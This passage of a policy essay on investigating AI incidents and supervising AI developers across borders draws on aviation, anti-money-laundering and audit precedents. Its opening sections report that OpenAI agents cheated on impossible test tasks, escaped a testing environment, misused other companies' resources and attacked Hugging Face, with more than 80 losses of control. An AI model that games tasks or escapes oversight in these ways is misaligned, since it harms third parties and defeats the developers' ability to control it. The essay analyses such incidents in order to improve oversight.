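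Under the proposal, investigators would ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the developer's remedy would work, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. To answer, they would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without some of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

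METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish basic facts first. By that standard, six days at OpenAI was a respectable start, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the whole investigation.

### A cause is not the same as a breach

State officials were meanwhile investigating whether OpenAI had broken the law. According to the Iowa Attorney General, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from the company in August, arguing that its failure to ensure its products were safe put their states at risk. Two days before METR's report appeared, Alabama announced that it had issued a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports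 that OpenAI had by then said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous. It also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

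The suit relies on California's unfair competition law and the law of public nuisance, which covers activities that endanger a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack.

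An investigator looking for causes asks what would have to change to prevent another attack. The impossible tasks were one cause, because they gave agents a reason to cheat. But the people who wrote the test did not make the tasks impossible on purpose and may not have breached any duty. A party can also be liable for conduct that did not cause the harm. If OpenAI misled customers about its safeguards, it may have broken the law even though its statements did not contribute to the attack.

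California also has to prove claims that METR never examined. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources. A company that ignored a warning is usually more to blame than one that missed it, and only records of what staff saw and decided can show which happened. The state doesn't yet appear to know who made the decisions. It is suing two OpenAI entities and "DOES 1-100", a standard placeholder in California for defendants whose names or roles the claimant hasn't yet established.

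Money may matter less in this case than the court order. California's unfair competition law allows a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a judge counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each customer the company had misled, the maximum could be enormous.

METR had no legal powers, yet it read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The California Attorney General had subpoenas, but complains that OpenAI answered them with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is the Attorney General's account, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state. A company would understandably be more open with researchers who could not sue it.

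The separation did not last long, because METR's findings were public. California's complaint gives the same figures as METR for the agents on the message board and in the attack, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The next developer's lawyers may well advise against inviting outside investigators.

### A board that investigates without punishing

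A permanent investigation board for AI could settle the terms of access before an incident happens. Annex 13 keeps aviation accident investigations separate from proceedings about blame. The contrast between METR's access and California's suggests that AI investigators would benefit from a similar rule.

A board that can't assign liability should still examine a company's decisions. American aviation investigators examined Boeing's decisions without ruling on liability. METR's investigation was narrower because of the terms it had agreed with OpenAI. A board that examined only the agents' behaviour would miss some of the causes that are easiest to fix, such as an alert that nobody was assigned to read.

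The United States has tried something similar for computer security. In 2022 the Biden administration set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members came from government and industry. It investigated how Chinese hackers read American officials' email in 2023 through Microsoft's systems. The board could neither punish Microsoft nor compel it to cooperate, but it concluded that the break-in was preventable and that the company's security culture was inadequate. It also found that the State Department had used detailed logs, for which Microsoft charged extra, to detect the hackers.

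The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating Chinese hacks of American phone companies. An AI board would need a stronger legal basis, including fixed terms for its members. It would also need the power to demand records, because a company with more to hide than Microsoft might not cooperate.

The hardest part of the design is deciding what evidence collected by a board courts may use. A developer could keep its most embarrassing emails out of a lawsuit by giving them to the board if everything the board collected were off limits. But staff would say as little as possible if nothing were protected. A workable rule would protect what people tell the board and the board's own conclusions, while leaving transcripts, test results and approvals available to courts as usual. The American aviation rule would not be enough in a case like California's,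 because it covers only lawsuits for damages, and California is seeking penalties and a court order.

Protecting witnesses matters less in AI than in aviation for the first steps in tracing an incident, because an agent's transcript can show what it did without anyone's testimony. It matters more for the later steps. A log may show that an alert went off on 26 June, but only the engineer who saw it can explain why she thought it was harmless. The door-plug investigation suggests that a legal promise of protection may not be enough to make her talk, so a board would need records made at the time as well as interviews.

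A no-blame board need not replace prosecutors and regulators. California could still sue, using records it had obtained for itself. Without such enforcement, developers might avoid the consequences of recklessness, which would be a serious problem. The board's job would be to secure the evidence early, for example by copying the logs and the model within days and keeping the copies where neither the developer nor its agents could alter them. It could then publish the basic facts within a month and take longer to investigate the causes in training.

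A board could not investigate every incident. OpenAI alone has reported more than 80 losses of control, and many were probably minor. Developers could log them all and send the board short notices, and the board would investigate those that caused serious harm or revealed a new kind of failure. It should also investigate some in which nobody noticed any damage. Anthropic's three break-ins caused less disruption than the attack on Hugging Face, but they revealed that a test environment could be open to the internet for months before either of the companies responsible for it found out.

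## Supervision across national borders

A supervisor can compel evidence only where its country's law applies, but a developer may train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third. In a hypothetical case, a clinic in Ghana uses an AI assistant to calculate medicine doses. An American developer trained the underlying model in California and runs it on servers in Ireland. If the assistant recommends a dangerous dose for a child, Ghana's regulator can demand the clinic's log, but the developer's log of the exchange is in Ireland, and its test results and release approvals are in California.

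The regulator can do little if the developer has no office in Ghana and refuses to hand over these records. Governments help one another gather evidence in criminal cases, but slowly. In 2013, President Obama's review group on surveillance estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests. If the developer kept its log for only six months, the EU's future minimum for high-risk systems, the log could be gone before the answer arrived. Some governments also restrict what companies may hand over. Under China's Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs official permission before giving foreign courts or police any data stored in China.

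Because developers want to sell in the EU, it can make them appoint a local representative and answer questions. Ghana's market is too small to give it the same leverage. *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure* (Venturini and Meira, 2026) points out that regulators in one country may examine an AI system closely while those in the next barely look at it. Companies can exploit this difference by choosing where to be legally present.

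### Auditing governments instead of airlines

The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, deals with a similar problem by auditing the laws, staff and other resources that governments use to oversee aviation. It leaves the inspection of companies, such as airlines and airport operators, to national authorities. From 2022 to 2024, its auditors used a list of 790 questions. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which it satisfies the auditors.

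The average score for 159 states rose from 62.5 percent in 2014 to 68.7 percent in 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*.

| What auditors examine | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation laws | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Licensing and approvals | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing inspections | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Fixing known problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

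States are better at passing laws than at acting on what their inspectors find. This could easily be true of AI as well, since a country can copy another's AI law in a few months but may need years to train people who can judge a safety test.

It is hard to tell how much the audits have helped. When ICAO compared successive audits of the same states, scores had risen in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fallen in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes this as a sign that audits work, but there was no comparison group of unaudited states. Flying has become very safe, with four fatal accidents on 38 million commercial flights in 2025 by ICAO's count, but much of the improvement is due to better technology.

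ICAO can publish a state's audit results, but it can't fine the state or ground its airlines. ICAO says states agree to publication in advance. It also puts a red flag beside a state's name if the state lets companies operate without meeting minimum requirements, this creates an immediate safety risk, and the state doesn't fix the problem quickly.

Other governments impose the penalties. After Thailand received a red flag in 2015, the American aviation regulator downgraded the country, which limited Thai airlines' flights to the United States. Flight Safety Foundation's *ICAO Lifts Thailand's Safety 'Red Flag'* (2017) reports that Thailand brought in British advisers and that ICAO lifted the flag in 2017. The EU goes further and can ban every airline from a country whose regulator fails in its duties. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update*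 (2026) reports that the EU was banning 126 airlines from 16 countries for this reason in June 2026. Such bans are hard on careful airlines, but give those airlines a strong reason to press their governments for reform.

Reform can take a long time. The EU has just removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from its list of banned airlines, in recognition of 20 years of progress (European Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026)).

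A powerful state can resist international supervision, as Russia did after invading Ukraine in 2022, when it put aircraft leased from foreign companies on its own register. International rules forbid registering an aircraft in two countries at once, partly because each country could assume that the other was checking its safety. In March 2022 ICAO asked Russia how it made sure that the aircraft had first left their old registers. According to an ICAO working paper, Russia did not supply evidence that they had, and the aircraft kept flying, so ICAO identified an immediate safety risk.

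The red flag was still in place in July 2025, when Russia protested to ICAO's Assembly. The Russian Federation's *ICAO Policies and Procedures for Assigning the Significant Safety Concern Status (SSC)* (2025) calls the flag politically motivated. It argues that thousands of Russian aircraft have only one registration and that ICAO never made a new visit. ICAO's question about the other aircraft remains unanswered. But the lack of a new visit is a real weakness, because Russia's official score of 80.69 percent still came from an audit in 2014 and 2015.

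Russia's score is so old partly because ICAO audits slowly. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) lists 20 audits and related checks in 2025, plus seven postponements. At that pace, it would take almost ten years to reach all 193 member states once. ICAO is considering an expiry date for old results. An expiry date would be even more important for AI, because a ten-year-old audit would predate every current product.

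### The lists that banks watch

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, has experts from other countries read a state's laws, visit for about two weeks and interview officials and banks. The experts rate the state against 40 recommendations and on 11 outcomes, such as whether it actually convicts money launderers and seizes their profits.

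The FATF puts states with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have promised to fix their weaknesses by agreed dates and accept closer monitoring (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). The "black list" is for the worst cases. In October 2026 it contained Iran and North Korea, against which the FATF calls for countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which it asks only for extra checks (Newsroom America, *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List*, 2026).

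The FATF has no power over banks, but banks read its lists and treat customers from listed countries with more suspicion. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, the economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Governments therefore usually cooperate. Bulgaria, Ivory Coast, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left the grey list in October 2026.

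*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites FATF figures showing that the share of countries complying with its recommendations rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022. It also notes that money laundering is hard to measure, so better compliance may not mean less crime. The FATF's own 2022 review found that 97 percent of the countries it had assessed had low or moderate effectiveness at getting banks and other firms to prevent money laundering. Many governments had evidently learned to write the laws that evaluators wanted to see. The FATF began a new round of evaluations that puts more weight on results, and published the first two, of Belgium and Malaysia, in 2025 (FATF, 2025).

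### How American inspectors got to see Chinese audit papers

The United States used a more direct threat to gain access to records in China. For more than a decade, China had refused, citing state secrets and national sovereignty, to give the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, full access to the Chinese auditors of companies listed in America.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. It required American exchanges to stop trading a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row, which Congress later shortened to two. The threat was serious because about 250 Chinese companies, together worth roughly $1 trillion, had American listings in early 2023.

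China gave way in August 2022 and agreed to let the PCAOB choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, read complete audit papers and interview the auditors. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by two firms. They found serious deficiencies in all four audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and in three of the four by PwC's Hong Kong firm. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, called the results unacceptable but said that such rates were not unexpected in a first inspection. Eight audits are too few to judge a country's auditors, and inspectors tend to choose risky audits. Still, investors had relied for years on audits that no outside inspector had been able to check.

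Two weeks before the agreement was signed, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited cost and low trading volumes, but leaving also kept their future audit papers away from the PCAOB. A state under pressure can thus offer access to most of its companies while withdrawing the ones it most wants to protect.

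Similar pressure would be weaker between the main AI powers. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their products in China, so China can't threaten to shut them out. The United States could ban a Chinese developer's website and app, but people could still run copies of its open-weight models.

### Certifying the states that supervise AI

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would apply the methods of ICAO and the FATF to AI. It would set minimum standards for supervision with the help of national regulators, then certify the states that meet them, but not individual developers.

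To earn a certificate, a state would have to pass suitable laws and show that its regulator could enforce them. In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, the state would license three things:

- Any model trained with more than 10^24 operations. The developer would describe the training data and computing in advance, and someone would assess the risks.
- Any firm that trains models above a certain amount of computing. It would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed earlier rules.
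- Any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. It would have to account for its chips, refuse unlicensed customers and report large training runs.

The first threshold is a tenth of the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and it would now cover many ordinary models. Trager and colleagues expected to adjust it as algorithms improved.

Certified states would enforce the system through trade. They would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states advanced chips. The organisation could make these restrictions a condition of keeping a certificate. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, so governments tend to leave it to someone else. Under this rule, a government would have to change its law and risk its own certificate to avoid imposing the restrictions.

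Chips are physical objects and only a few companies make the best ones, so the export rule could work. The import rule looks much harder to enforce. If a carmaker in a certified state used a coding agent from an uncertified one to write part of its braking software, a customs officer couldn't tell by inspecting the car. Officials would need reliable records of which AI systems had contributed to each product, and companies don't generally keep them. A more realistic rule would start with AI services that people use directly, such as chatbots and agents, and with cloud computing.

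Trager and colleagues compare their plan with an agency that would inspect AI projects directly, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency in 2023. A looser option is mutual recognition, in which states accept one another's audits instead of repeating them. Electrical safety already works partly this way, with national testing bodies reviewing one another.

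| | Certifying states | Inspecting developers | Mutual recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reads a developer's records | National supervisor | International inspectors | National supervisor or auditor |
| What other states learn | Whether the supervisor is competent | Whether the developer complies | The audit's conclusions |
| Penalty for refusing | Loss of trade | Referral to the UN Security Council | Repeated audits abroad |
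| Closest precedent | ICAO, FATF | IAEA | Aircraft approvals |

### If a state refuses

North Korea shows the limits of direct inspection. In 1993 it refused to let the IAEA visit two suspicious sites. The agency gave a clear warning by reporting this to the Security Council, but its inspectors couldn't force their way in. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006. A Security Council referral would be even less useful against the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, because both can veto the council's resolutions.

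Certification puts much more pressure on a small state that needs foreign markets, as Thailand found, than it would on the United States. If the United States stayed outside, certified states would have to give up American AI to enforce the rules, and few governments would ask that of their companies. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a few key markets left the stronger version of their agreement, others might follow.

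Mutual recognition has the mildest penalty, since a state that refuses loses only a convenience, but two willing states can start without waiting for others.

### If a state protects its own developer

A government may supervise a national champion leniently because it wants the jobs, tax revenue or a military advantage. Certification is poor at detecting this because the certifier examines the supervisor's laws, staff and procedures. The American aviation regulator had all of these and still missed Boeing's confusing instructions for removing parts. An AI regulator could similarly keep excellent files on a developer without ever questioning it rigorously.

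Mutual recognition has the same weakness, and the 737 MAX is again the best example. Other countries had largely relied on American approval of the aircraft. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded it first and the EU followed, but the American regulator did not ground it until March 13. European officials then did their own review and let it fly again two months after the Americans did. Mutual recognition can survive such a failure only if each state keeps enough experts to check for itself when it has doubts.

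Direct inspection works best here, as the PCAOB's discoveries in Hong Kong suggest, but a certifier could use part of the method. Besides reading the national supervisor's procedures, it could choose a few of the supervisor's completed cases at random and have foreign experts re-examine the evidence. If they kept finding problems that the supervisor had missed, the state would lose its certificate. ICAO is moving in this direction and has trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether a safety procedure is followed in practice or only written down.

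### If a state fears espionage

Many governments would suspect foreign inspectors of spying, with some reason. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Intelligence agencies would have even more reason to recruit an AI inspector who had learned a developer's best training methods.

The best argument for certifying states is that each national supervisor keeps its own developers' secrets. Letting foreign experts re-examine a supervisor's cases would weaken that protection, so states might accept such experts only from allies, or only for cases that don't involve training methods.

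Even with certification, an international body would need some information that developers want to keep secret. To set a sensible limit on computing, for example, officials need to know how efficient the best algorithms have become, and a developer that has just made its training ten times cheaper won't want to tell them. Trager and colleagues point to the IAEA, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by restricting it to a few staff and punishing leaks, but they doubt that these measures would be enough for the most valuable secrets.

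The International Civil Aviation Organization publishes its safety findings but shares its security findings only with other governments, because terrorists could use them. An international AI body could likewise publish how well a state investigates incidents while withholding how well that state's developers guard their model weights. Mathematical proofs about training and computing could eventually replace some inspections, but they are not yet practical for the largest models.

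### What governments have agreed so far

No international body can inspect an AI developer or certify its supervisor. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI, and a Global Dialogue where governments and others discuss how to govern it. Neither covers military AI. The Dialogue first met in July 2026 and is due to meet again in 2027. Like the UN's climate panel, the scientific panel can tell governments what researchers know, but it can't demand a developer's logs.

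The United States has opposed even this panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February 2026, 117 states voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, told the Security Council in 2025 that the country rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". Bloomberg reported that President Trump told foreign leaders in November 2026 that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

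China supports a larger role for international institutions. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which China wanted to host in Shanghai. The proposal mainly covered sharing technology and coordinating rules, and did not include access for foreign inspectors to Chinese developers. It may still appeal to countries that want affordable AI more than they want audits. But other governments would have reason to doubt a supervisor based in a country with several leading developers, whether that country was China or the United States.

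In November 2024, government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Commission formed a network to develop common ways of testing models. China was not among them. In one exercise, members tested the same models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. A supervisor in Kenya could learn from such a test that an American developer's English results are a poor guide to how well its safeguards work in Swahili. The network has no power to demand records, but shared test methods would make it easier for states to recognise one another's audits later.

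### Countries outside the main AI powers

In 2024, a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none of seven prominent international AI initiatives. These countries still use AI products but have little say over the rules.

Several proposals address problems they share, though they don't all want the same thing. Venturini and Meira, who work for the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales, want a permanent international mechanism for documenting harm from AI. It would collect evidence from unions, journalists and affected communities, who often notice a problem long before researchers study it. Venturini and Meira would also strengthen the UN's existing human rights bodies, which already receive evidence and make recommendations. Neither measure would give Ghana's regulator the developer's log, but a shared record of similar complaints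 in six other countries would make the regulator's request much harder to ignore.

*Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (Kaspersen and Wallach, 2023) proposed a global observatory with four registers, covering incidents, new uses of AI, the history of each system, and the origins of its data, code and model. The system history would include tests, updates and other countries' experience, so a health ministry that couldn't afford its own tests could look up tests done by others. The registers would depend on honest and complete reports, but the plan gave the observatory itself no inspectors to check them.

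Certification could easily become another barrier for poorer states, because building an AI regulator is expensive and states that fail certification would lose access to chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that the new organisation could monitor firms for states that request it. ICAO's record gives some hope that regulators can improve. In West and Central Africa, the average score for overseeing aircraft maintenance and airworthiness rose from 53 to 78 percent between 2014 and 2024. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from four countries went there to train its staff.

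### The danger of a powerful global supervisor

An organisation that could cut a country off from chips and AI services would have enormous power, and whoever controlled the organisation could use that power for other purposes. Trager and colleagues would consider reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the IAEA does for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. This might persuade those states to join, but they could then write standards that their own developers already met and newcomers couldn't afford to meet.

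Governments can also misuse international standards at home. Some have used the FATF's rules on terrorist financing as an excuse to restrict charities that criticised them, and the FATF revised the relevant recommendation in 2023 partly to discourage this. If an international standard required detailed logs of AI use, an authoritarian government could similarly claim that it had to read its citizens' conversations to comply.

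A mistake by a single global supervisor would also affect everyone. When regulators disagree, as they did over the 737 MAX, the more cautious ones can act first and the others can learn from the result. Kaspersen and Wallach accept in their submission that some competition between regulators is useful, but warn that too much lets companies move to wherever the rules are weakest.

Certifying states creates less of this danger than inspecting developers directly, because the international body never holds the developers' records. Its members could reduce the danger further by making every certificate expire unless renewed, publishing the reasons for each refusal and letting a state appeal to independent judges. Its standards could also forbid members from using the required logs to monitor political opinions.

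A short treaty could solve Ghana's problem without a world supervisor. It could follow Annex 13, under which the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation and the country that designed the aircraft helps. Ghana would investigate the dangerous dose, and American and Irish officials would have to secure the developer's records within days and answer Ghana's questions about them, but they wouldn't have to share the model's weights or training methods. The United States might refuse to sign this too, but it has accepted the same duty for American aircraft since the mid-20th century.
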